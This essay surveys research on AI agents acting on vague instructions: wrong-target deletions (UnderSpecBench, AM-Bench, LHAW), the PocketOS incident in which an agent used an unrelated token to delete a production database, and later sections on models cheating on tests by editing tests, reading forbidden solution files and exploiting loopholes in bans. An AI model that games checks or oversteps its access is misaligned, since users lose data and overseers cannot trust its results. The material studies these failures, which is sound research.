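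### Habit or nearest satisfier?

An arm that repeats a habitual movement and an agent that takes the nearest satisfier can both bring the wrong folder, but for different reasons. The second agent uses the words to find everything that fits, then chooses by distance. The arm may not use the words at all, or may use them only to recall a place. These tests would tell the two apart:

| Change | Agent that takes the nearest satisfier | Arm that repeats a habit |
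|---|---|---|
| Name a different object | Goes to the new object | Goes to a familiar place |
| Move the named object | Goes to its new position | Goes to its old position |
| Name an object that isn't there | Has no candidate to reach for | Reaches anyway |
| Swap which of two matching objects is nearer | Switches to the other object | Goes to the same place as before |

Most recent studies have used the first three tests. Their results show habits, so they aren't evidence that these models prefer whatever is closest.

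The results of Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, are harder to classify. They trained π0.5 on scenes in which only the words identified the target. With six objects on the table, the model reached the named one 74% of the time. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the model reached that one 72% of the time, so the words influenced its choice. But it also reached for an object in 99% of trials when the instruction named something that wasn't there, and in every trial when there was no instruction or only the word "object".

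All six things on the table fit the word "object", so a nearest-satisfier agent would take the closest. The researchers counted a reach for any of the six, so their results don't show whether π0.5 did this. The words affected where the arm went but hardly affected whether it moved. Similarly, *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports that models often picked up the only object on the table even when the instruction named something else. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that naming an absent object changed the movements predicted by π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7, much less than reversing a direction such as "left" did.

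Whether a robot should ask depends partly on whether it can use the answer. An agent that takes the nearest satisfier can, because "the one on the left" leaves it with a single candidate. An arm that follows a habit may ignore the answer. In one of Fang and colleagues' real-world tests, π0.5 was trained on 20 demonstrations with the middle one of three identical cups and one with each of the others. When told to take the left cup, it reached that cup in 20% of trials. Asking a speaker who wanted the left cup would therefore have raised the chance of success by at most 0.2. If asking carries a penalty of 2, it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake is more than 10.

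Better training makes the answer more useful, but the robot must still be kept from moving before it has asked. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) adds a separate stage for this. If someone says "Give me the mug" and there are several mugs, the system asks questions until the instruction is clear, and only then starts to move. The model that decides whether to ask may also need prompting, since *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models without specific guidance tended to overestimate how well they understood vague commands.

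## Language-model agents and uncertain targets

A coding agent can make mistakes that are much harder to reverse than a robot picking up the wrong cup. If a developer tells it to delete "the old branch" of a project that has several old branches, the agent can delete one of them and report that the job is done. Her request is an *underspecified instruction*, one that leaves the action, the target or the limits open. Deleting a branch she wanted to keep would be a *wrong-target action*, an action on an object other than the intended one.

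### Deleting "the old one"

UnderSpecBench, the test described in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measures how often agents make this mistake. It has 69 families of routine software operations, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a real incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documentation. Some of the tasks draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

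For each family, the researchers wrote one complete instruction and varied its wording in three ways. They used four levels of clarity for the action and four for the target, which ranged from a full, unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects. They also placed the work either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions per family, or 2,208 prompts in all. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same within each family, so only the wording differed.

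The agents could run commands without approval. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. It recorded a safe success if the agent had done the intended thing and nothing else, a wrong target if the agent had changed some other object, and excessive scope if the agent had gone further than necessary, for example by using a more destructive command. A run could have both faults.

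As the target became vaguer, agents acted somewhat less often and much less accurately:

| Wording of the target | Agent acted | Safe success when it acted | Wrong target when it acted | Excessive scope when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, unique name | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest description | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |

Wrong-target actions therefore rose from about 7% of all runs to about 45%. In the logs, agents pick a plausible object from the local context and act on it without checking which one the user meant. Vagueness about the action did less harm, lowering safe success among runs with an action from 50.9% to 29.4%. The researchers explain that an agent can often work out what to do if it knows exactly which object the user means.

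Violations, counting both wrong targets and excessive scope, occurred in 27.0–46.3% of all runs and 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted. The paper's abstract gives the second range but describes it only as a share "of runs". The next table shows both rates for each combination of model and *harness*, the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its commands.

| Model and harness | Safe success | Wrong target | Any violation, all runs | Any violation, when it acted | Asked the user |
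|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 31.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 20.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 15.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 13.1% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |

DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rates of both safe success and wrong targets because it acted in 83% of runs. A test that counted only successes would rank it first despite its wrong targets.

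Warnings of damage made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones, and when they acted, they chose the wrong target about 37% of the time in both cases. Under the act-or-ask rule, a larger possible loss should lead an agent to ask even when it is fairly sure of the target. These agents responded a little to doubt about the target and hardly at all to the size of the possible loss. The test was limited because it had only two levels of damage and changed only the wording, so an agent that looked around the system would have found the same files either way.

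The kind of task mattered much more. Agents went too far in 14–38% of runs when the task was to change a single self-contained object, such as a build file. The rate was 60% for deployment and traffic tasks and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring tasks. In these last two groups, the agent has to act through shared settings, so even a command aimed at a plausible object can affect the whole system.

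### Rules nobody gave the agent

UnderSpecBench mainly tests whether agents can tell which object the user means. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of gap in instructions with others. It adapts 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or compiling a sales report, and uses seven versions of each. One version is complete. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the intended task and broke none of its constraints.

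| Version of the task | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

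The versions with ambiguous context most resemble the problem of the two folders. In the sales task, for example, the complete version identifies the authoritative data source, while the ambiguous one includes an instruction to work out the right context from the available sources. Success fell from 76.5% to 27.8% when the context was ambiguous, mostly because agents didn't finish the task as intended.

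When the task left out the constraints, agents completed it 77.5% of the time, slightly more often than with full information. But no run succeeded, because every agent that finished had broken one of the omitted constraints.

There is a case for scoring agents this way, because a user who forgets to mention a restriction still wants it followed, like the parent who never mentioned dice. If the agent opens a file of credentials, she has a security problem whether or not she told it not to. She can take the zero as a warning that these agents won't supply the missing rule.

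The zero is an unfair measure of the agents' judgment, however. In the complete version of the meeting task, one tool's description warns that the tool exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints describes the same tool as a way to "get the complete validation packet for this task", and the request tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". A careful human assistant might well open the packet too. The unstated rule would fail the officious bystander's test, since it wasn't obvious to the agent. The result also can't separate careful agents from careless ones, because all 20 combinations of model and harness scored zero.

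The version with ambiguous constraints is fairer because its request still forbids the agent from retrieving anything clearly secret. Even in that version, the tool's description presents the packet as necessary to complete the submission. A better test would leave out the rule but keep the warning about credentials, so that an agent that opened the packet would have ignored a danger it could see.

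This objection is weaker against UnderSpecBench. The user hasn't told the agent which branch she means, but the agent can see that several fit the instruction. If it asks or leaves the branches alone, the test doesn't record a wrong target.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tried to remove unfair cases before testing. They created underspecified instructions by deleting details from complete ones, which can accidentally produce a different but clear request. For example, if someone shortens "all users aged 18 to 34" to "all users", an agent that returns everyone has followed the new instruction. Pu and colleagues looked for versions in which every attempt reached the same "wrong" result, and had a language model judge whether that result satisfied the shortened request. Of 233 versions made from one set of office tasks, they classed 18 as new tasks and removed them.

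### What an answer is worth

The final LHAW collection has 285 underspecified versions of long tasks, drawn from three existing benchmarks. Pu and colleagues started with tasks that models could already complete, at least in part, so that failures would more likely come from the missing information. They ran each version with and without a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, who would supply only the deleted details.

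The next table gives results for tasks that use many different tools and for code repair tasks. Success means that at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Tool tasks: attempts with a question | Tool tasks: success without and with the user | Code repair: attempts with a question | Code repair: success without and with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
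| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Asking questions recovered much of the performance lost on the tool tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 47% to 78%, compared with 100% when it had the full instructions. On the office tasks, the models gained only 4 to 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on all three benchmarks, but on the tool and office tasks it gained the least, or close to the least, per question.

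Pu and colleagues also found that a vague detail could be harder for an agent to handle than a missing one. When an instruction mentioned "the file" without specifying which, agents often made a confident but wrong assumption. When the instruction left the detail out altogether, an agent might notice the gap and ask. A vague phrase still has satisfiers, so the agent can pick one and carry on.

The results from AM-Bench fit this explanation. Agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 13.2% when it was ambiguous. Nobody answered these questions, which partly explains why agents did worse with missing goals than with ambiguous ones. To estimate the value of an answer, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run containing a question with the same agent's average result under full information. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing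 goals, overtaking ambiguous goals, which rose from 25.0% to 31.6%. With ambiguous context, it rose from 27.8% to 34.4%. With missing constraints, it reached only 3.2%, because agents asked in 4.9% of those runs. These estimates assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then does as well as if it had known from the start.

Agents can adjust to how burdensome their questions are when someone tells them. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and counted its questions over 300 attempts at the tool tasks. They measured the gain from having a user to ask as the increase in the average share of intermediate goals the agent reached.

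| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Available but working on other things | 241 | 23.8 |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The 62 questions that separate the first two rows added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added only 2.3. The model also asked less often when the missing detail was one that agents could usually infer. However, besides stating the burden of asking, the description of the supervisor told the agent not to guess, and the description of the executive told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment therefore shows that the model followed instructions about when to ask, but it gives weaker evidence that the model weighed that burden for itself.

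### The model or the software around it

A user who wants fewer wrong targets might choose a model that asks more questions, or a harness that makes asking easier. UnderSpecBench allows a partial comparison of these options. Within the OpenCode harness, the share of runs with a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 38.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Switching harnesses raised Haiku's rate only to 44.5%, under Claude Code, but roughly tripled the rate for Codex-5.1-mini, from 10.5% under OpenCode to 31.8% under Codex.

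Under OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini often stopped after an analysis or a trial run without asking anything. Stopping avoids acting on the wrong target, but the user may not realise that the agent needs something from her. The researchers suspect that Codex offers a more explicit way to ask, though they didn't test this by adding such a tool to OpenCode.

Agents in UnderSpecBench also asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently as the action did. Haiku under Claude Code asked in 63.1% of runs at the third level of vagueness about the action and in 49.6% at the fourth. An agent that lacks a target can easily ask, for example, which of three branches the user means, but it may have more trouble finding a specific question when the action is very unclear.

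AM-Bench tested every model with every harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents using NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. The averages for the five models ranged from 6.8% to 18.2%. The harnesses differed more than the models when NullClaw was included, but less when it was excluded.

Neither average predicts individual combinations well. DeepSeek-v4-pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% and 19.4%. The task also matters. In LHAW, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of attempts at office tasks and 11% at code repair. In most of these comparisons, the model explained more of the difference than the harness did, but one unusual harness could have a larger effect than the model, so developers have to test the combination that people will use.

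### Training agents to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. But an ordinary reward for finishing the task encourages guessing, and a reward for asking encourages unnecessary questions. Some recent methods instead reward a question for how much its answer reveals.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model, the clarifier, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal G. They calculate how likely the clarifier thinks G is before and after the answer, and set the reward as

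R = (1/n) × [ln P(G | conversation, question, answer) − ln P(G | conversation)]

where n is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, needed to write the goal out. Suppose the goal is a single token and two folders are equally likely. An answer that settles the matter raises the probability from 1/2 to 1 and earns ln 2, or about 0.69. An answer that changes nothing earns 0, as does not asking. The simulated user gives information only in reply to specific questions, so the clarifier can't earn a reward with a general request for more detail.

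On simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel, this training improved success by an average of 3.7% across five agents, compared with no clarification, and added 0.3 steps per task. In a smaller comparison using a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters, success was 15.4% with no clarifier, 14.9% with an untrained one and 17.8% with a trained one. Training reduced the clarifier's interventions from 4.2 per task to 1.3. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2%, lower than with no clarifier.

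In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) added a reward for asking clarifying questions at the right time. A model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one. On questions about financial tables, their 7-billion-parameter model learned to ask about 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.581 for a version that had learned only from examples and never asked.

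Even so, the trained model would interrupt people unnecessarily fairly often. Only about 16% of requests in that dataset are ambiguous, so at those rates roughly three in five of the requests it asked about would be clear. The test also involved answering questions, so a wrong guess produced a wrong figure and didn't destroy anything.

A simpler approach needs no training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompted agents to give two numbers at each step, one for confidence in the next action and one for doubt about what the user wants. If the doubt reaches a set threshold, the agent asks the user. A single confidence score can't support this decision, since it may be low only because the task is difficult, and the user can't help with that.

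Matsnev tested agents on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. A single score measured how well the agents asked about those tasks without asking about the others. Averaged over five models, Matsnev's method raised this score by 73% compared with agents that reported a single confidence score, and by 36% compared with agents that also kept a record of their earlier confidence scores. Like KnowNo, the method ignores how serious a mistake would be.

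### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database lists the event. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the PocketOS founder's account, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data.

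The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that contained the production database, which took nine seconds.

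*Coding Agents Are Guessing* presents the incident as an example of underspecification, in which the user meant the staging environment but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. The first-hand accounts support this only in part. The agent did act on production data during a staging task, but according to both accounts, nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent chose both the operation and the target, and the user hadn't given it an ambiguous description to interpret, such as "the old volume". The case is therefore better evidence about unstated limits than about ambiguous references.

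The limits may in fact have been stated. Crane reports that the project's configuration included explicit safety rules. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation would make this a wrong-target action, but it is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible account whether or not it describes what led to the action.

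The two accounts differ on other points. Crane wrote his account roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and he believed the newer data might be lost. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all of it, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular uses. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but accepted that Railway's process hadn't made clear which kind to choose.

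They agree that Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once. Railway's website already delayed the same action by 48 hours, and after the incident Railway extended the delay to the interface. The delay reduces the loss when an agent acts on the wrong target, even if the agent is no better at choosing targets. Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete alone. That would help only if people read what they are approving, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests.

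### Did the agents choose the cheapest candidate?

An agent that deletes the wrong branch may have chosen the one that took the least effort, the first in a list, the one with the oldest date or the one whose name looked most disposable. UnderSpecBench records that the target was wrong but doesn't measure the effort of reaching each candidate, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. AM-Bench and LHAW can't either. The models are a further limitation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small and newer versions have replaced most of the models in all three tests.

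Some results suggest that agents don't simply minimise effort. In AM-Bench, they used an average of 181,100 tokens per run when the context was ambiguous, about 69% more than with full information. Huang and colleagues think agents used some of these tokens to find and compare possible sources. An agent that took the first source that fitted would have had less to read.

Studies of shopping agents come closer to varying search effort. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which assistants receive proposals from several businesses. Every model tested favoured the first proposal to arrive. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time, and assistants often chose the second or third no more than 7% of the time. The order of businesses in search results had a much smaller effect. The researchers concluded that the assistants were accepting the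 first adequate offer without really comparing it with the others.

*PriceBench* (2026) cites this result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast replies over good quality. It checks for this effect first, because if an agent always accepts the first offer, its choices don't show whether it prefers low prices or good hotels.

The assistant saves effort in choosing, like the helper who brings the first blue folder he sees, but buying from the second business might take exactly the same steps. The experiment also didn't penalize the assistants for waiting, so they may have taken the first offer out of habit, regardless of any penalty for looking further.

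In 20 shopping tasks, *CAVEAT* (2026) moved an inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the results without changing the request or the products on sale. Agents relied too heavily on what they saw early, which did the most harm when the best product was far down the list. They often stopped after comparing a few products that met the basic requirements. This would be a sensible way to save effort if the first results were a fair sample, but a seller who controls the order can exploit it.

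Training may reduce the tendency. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes three buyers who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained selling agent dealt only with the highest bidder, whose real budget was $25.40, and missed another who could pay $40.11. A trained agent tested all three buyers before choosing one.

Agents can also search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents often kept searching after judging the results useless. Most of the experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the researchers told agents that searches were limited or costly, the agents stopped at different points, but still didn't reliably base the decision to stop on what they had found. Someone who saw only the shorter searches might think the agents were weighing effort against results.

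*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out what weighing the two properly would involve for an agent that needs one missing detail and can either search for it or ask a person. Once the agent has asked, another search is worthwhile while the reply is pending if

q × (η + w/a) > cost of the search

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the fee for an answer, 1/a is the expected number of periods the agent waits and w is the cost of each period. With q = 0.2, η = 1, 1/a = 5 and w = 1, a search is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.2 × (1 + 5 × 1) = 1.2. An agent that hasn't yet asked would also save the fee for submitting a question if it found the detail on its own, so a higher submission fee justifies more searching. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the submission fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

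Researchers could test directly whether agents take the cheapest satisfier by adapting the robot test that swaps which of two matching objects is nearer. They could tell an agent to delete "the old branch" when two branches fit equally well, and arrange the files so that one takes a single command to delete and the other takes five. They would then swap which branch takes one command, keeping the names, dates and list order unchanged, and see whether the agent switched branches.

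## Changing the world to fit the description

An agent choosing between two old branches can only pick from what already exists, but some agents can also change an object to fit a description. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) describe an early example in *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software company where agents did office work and messaged colleagues played by a language model. In one task, the agent needed to ask a particular colleague a question but couldn't find them on the company's chat program, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's name.

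These agents are now outdated, and the best one completed only 30% of the 175 tasks. Xu and colleagues report the renaming as a surprising mistake and did not measure how often agents did such things. Unlike in the wrong-target actions described above, nobody fitted the description until the agent changed a user's name, and that user knew no more about the question than before.

### Finding a satisfier and making one

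A *created satisfier* fits the description only because the agent changed something. Suppose a red folder is 1 step from the helper, next to some blue paper, and wrapping the folder in the paper takes as much effort as one step. The helper can then deliver a blue folder with 2 steps' worth of effort, while folder A still takes 3.

A planner whose only goal is to have a blue folder on the desk would colour a folder blue, because it checks the colour at the end of the plan. One remedy is to require that the folder was already blue when the person asked for it.

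That works for "the blue folder", but not for requests such as "paint the fence white" or "make the tests pass". These describe something that isn't true yet, so the agent has to make it true. It can be hard to tell which changes the speaker wants. Someone who asks for a white fence cares about the colour, but someone who asks for a colleague by name is using the name to find a particular person. Giving that name to someone else would defeat the purpose, though few speakers would think to say so.

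### What extra options do

An agent that can create satisfiers has more options than one that can only find them. There is a simple argument that this makes the cheapest choice less reliable. It has four premises:

1. The agent takes the cheapest option that fits the description.
2. The larger set of options includes everything in the smaller set.
3. Each option costs the same as before.
4. The intended outcome was already in the smaller set.

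If S is the smaller set and T the larger, then

lowest cost in T ≤ lowest cost in S

because the cheapest member of S is still available in T. If the intended outcome is the cheapest in T, it must also have been the cheapest in S, since S contains nothing that T doesn't. But the reverse can fail, because one of the new options may be cheaper.

| Folder she wants | Agent can fetch A (3) or B (5) | Agent can also wrap the red folder (2) |
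|---|---|---|
| A | Brings A: right | Wraps the red folder: wrong |
| B | Brings A: wrong | Wraps the red folder: wrong |

Under these premises, adding options can make a right choice wrong but can't correct a wrong one. If the costs are all different and unrelated to what she wants, the intended outcome is the cheapest of n options with probability 1/n. Choosing the cheapest is therefore right half the time with two folders, but only a tenth of the time with ten options.

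The fourth premise fails if a new ability makes the intended outcome possible for the first time. For example, if her folder is in a locked cabinet, a helper can only bring the wrong one until given the key.

The third premise is doubtful too, because new abilities often change how much effort each option takes. Suppose a programming agent can repair a fault with 10 units of effort or alter the test that reveals it with 3. If the agent becomes a better programmer and the repair now takes 2 units, the easiest option becomes the right one, which is to repair the fault. But if practice also reduces the effort of altering the test to 1 unit, the agent still alters the test.

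The first premise leaves out any attempt to work out what she meant. A more capable agent may be better at this and realise that nobody who asks for the blue folder wants a red one wrapped in paper. That helps only if the agent acts on what it has understood. Let p(x) and L be the chance of acceptance and the loss from the act-or-ask rule, and let λ be the weight the agent gives to that loss. The agent then chooses the option with the lowest

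c(x) + λ × (1 − p(x)) × L

Suppose L is 10 and the agent correctly estimates p as 0.9 for folder A and 0.01 for the wrapped folder. With λ at 1, A scores 4 and the wrapped folder 11.9, so the agent brings A. With λ at 0, the scores are 3 and 2. The agent then wraps the red folder even though, by its own estimate, she almost certainly won't want it, much as the models did in the gold-ring experiment.

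### The mother in the burning building

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, have long used wishes to discuss created satisfiers. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a person in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

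Blowing up the building could satisfy the wish "Get my mother out of the building", but the wish sounds safe because a human rescuer would never consider doing that. Yudkowsky argues that banning bad outcomes one at a time can't make the wish safe, because there are too many to foresee. He concludes that it is safe only if whatever grants it shares all the wisher's standards for judging the result.

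How badly the wish goes also depends on how strongly the device favours distance. Suppose that, without the device, firefighters would rescue her in 1 future in 10 and an explosion would throw her clear in 1 in a million. If the device only required her to be outside within 20 minutes, a rescue would be 100,000 times as likely as an explosion. An explosion would become more likely than a rescue only if the device favoured the extra distance by a factor of more than 100,000.

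Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* (2016) names the general problem that the highest-scoring way to meet a goal tends to be extreme. People may regard the result as a strange example of what they wanted, or as no example at all. Suppose someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron that takes four buckets of water. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workplace. If it scores 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, it may still keep pouring to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximising one thing tends to push everything the goal leaves open to an extreme. Minimising effort can do the same, since an agent that only has to produce something blue could cover any object with blue paper.

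The same article contains an early version of the argument about extra options. An agent that has learned to value human smiles may at first be able to produce them only by making people happy, so it seems to work well. If it later becomes able to manufacture vast numbers of tiny smiling faces, those score higher under the same goal. Testing the weaker agent would not have revealed this. Yudkowsky presents this as a hypothesis and assumes that an agent won't care what people meant unless someone builds it to care.

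Another image in this literature is a learner that looks at a pointing finger instead of what it points to. If people teach an AI system about good outcomes by choosing examples, the system may learn to aim for "whatever people would choose". That goal fits every example, but the system could achieve it by manipulating the people. In the simulated company, the colleague's name pointed to the intended person, but the agent gave that name to someone else.

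In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that his essay was about how much it takes to make a system *want* the right outcome, not whether it can predict what people want. He was replying to the common objection that modern language models understand ordinary wishes and can infer, for example, that the speaker in the burning building story wants her mother alive. He said the essay had never claimed otherwise, and that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI.

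This is a fair reading of the essay, but the objection still removes part of the difficulty. If a model already has a good idea of what people would accept, nobody needs to write out every standard by hand. In the formula above, such a model estimates p well, but developers still have to make λ large enough. Researchers can measure how far developers have succeeded.

### Tests that only a wrong program can pass

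Software tests are a convenient way to measure this. A test is a short program that checks whether another program gives the expected result, and developers treat passing tests as a sign that their software works. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software so that an agent can pass only by violating the written specification. For example, the specification might call for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. An agent can pass by making an exception for 7, but the function is then wrong.

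In the "one-off" version, the researchers changed one expected result. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original check and added another that contradicted it. They told models to prioritize the specification and not to modify the tests. An honest agent should therefore fail every task, and the share of tasks that a model passes is its cheating rate.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs but 2.9% of the one-off short problems. On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one case, two checks required the same value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 replaced the value with an object that counted as equal to any text, so both checks passed.

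Clearer instructions greatly reduced cheating on the conflicting short problems, cutting GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt instructed models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so a model that cheated was still obeying half of it. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time under the next prompt, which didn't mention passing the tests. o3 cheated on 33% of the problems even under the strictest prompt, which instructed models to stop and explain any flawed test.

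Wording made less difference to the repairs, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting the models stop and call for a human lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models still do this. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks. These figures don't show that models have become worse since 2025, because rates depend heavily on the prompt. The same four models cheated at most 2% of the time on another benchmark, EvilGenie, so no single benchmark measures a general tendency to cheat.

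### Forbidding a shortcut

Roth and colleagues also built their own test, in which a shortcut is available but unnecessary. They placed a folder containing the solution and the hidden tests inside each of 89 programming tasks, and monitored the files for access. Each model attempted the tasks with no warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows how often each model used the forbidden files.

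| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

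The first column may exaggerate the problem. A note in the folder described the files but didn't forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. Some users also might not mind a copied solution, since it works, unlike a program that treats 7 as an exception.

The second column is closer to ordinary use, because a user can ask for an honest solution without knowing which shortcuts exist. That general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate went up. Even a specific ban can have a loophole. Told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that it could still run the files, since the instruction only mentioned reading. It treated the ban as another description to satisfy with the least effort.

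### Harder tasks and stronger models

If models take shortcuts to save effort, they should do so more often on harder tasks, where the honest solution takes more work. Roth and colleagues found that models did use the forbidden files more on harder tasks. Gui (2026) reports a similar pattern in *Coding or Cheating* among nine models working on 20 software tasks. He had removed the answers beforehand, but every model except Claude Opus 4.8 searched for them, mostly on the hardest tasks.

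ImpossibleBench found the opposite. Agents cheated more on tasks that had been easier in their original form. This makes sense because no honest solution could pass those tests, so difficulty could only make the shortcut harder to find. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents still needed time to understand the software before they could cheat.

The effect of greater ability also depends on whether an honest solution exists. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 tasks that agents could solve honestly, from a small data reader to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every model did well on the visible tests, but stronger models lost fewer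 marks on the hidden ones.

This supports the idea that greater ability can make the intended outcome easier to achieve. However, the gap between the two scores also includes honest mistakes, so we can't use it to tell how often weaker models cheated. In one clear case of cheating, an agent asked to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run, produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

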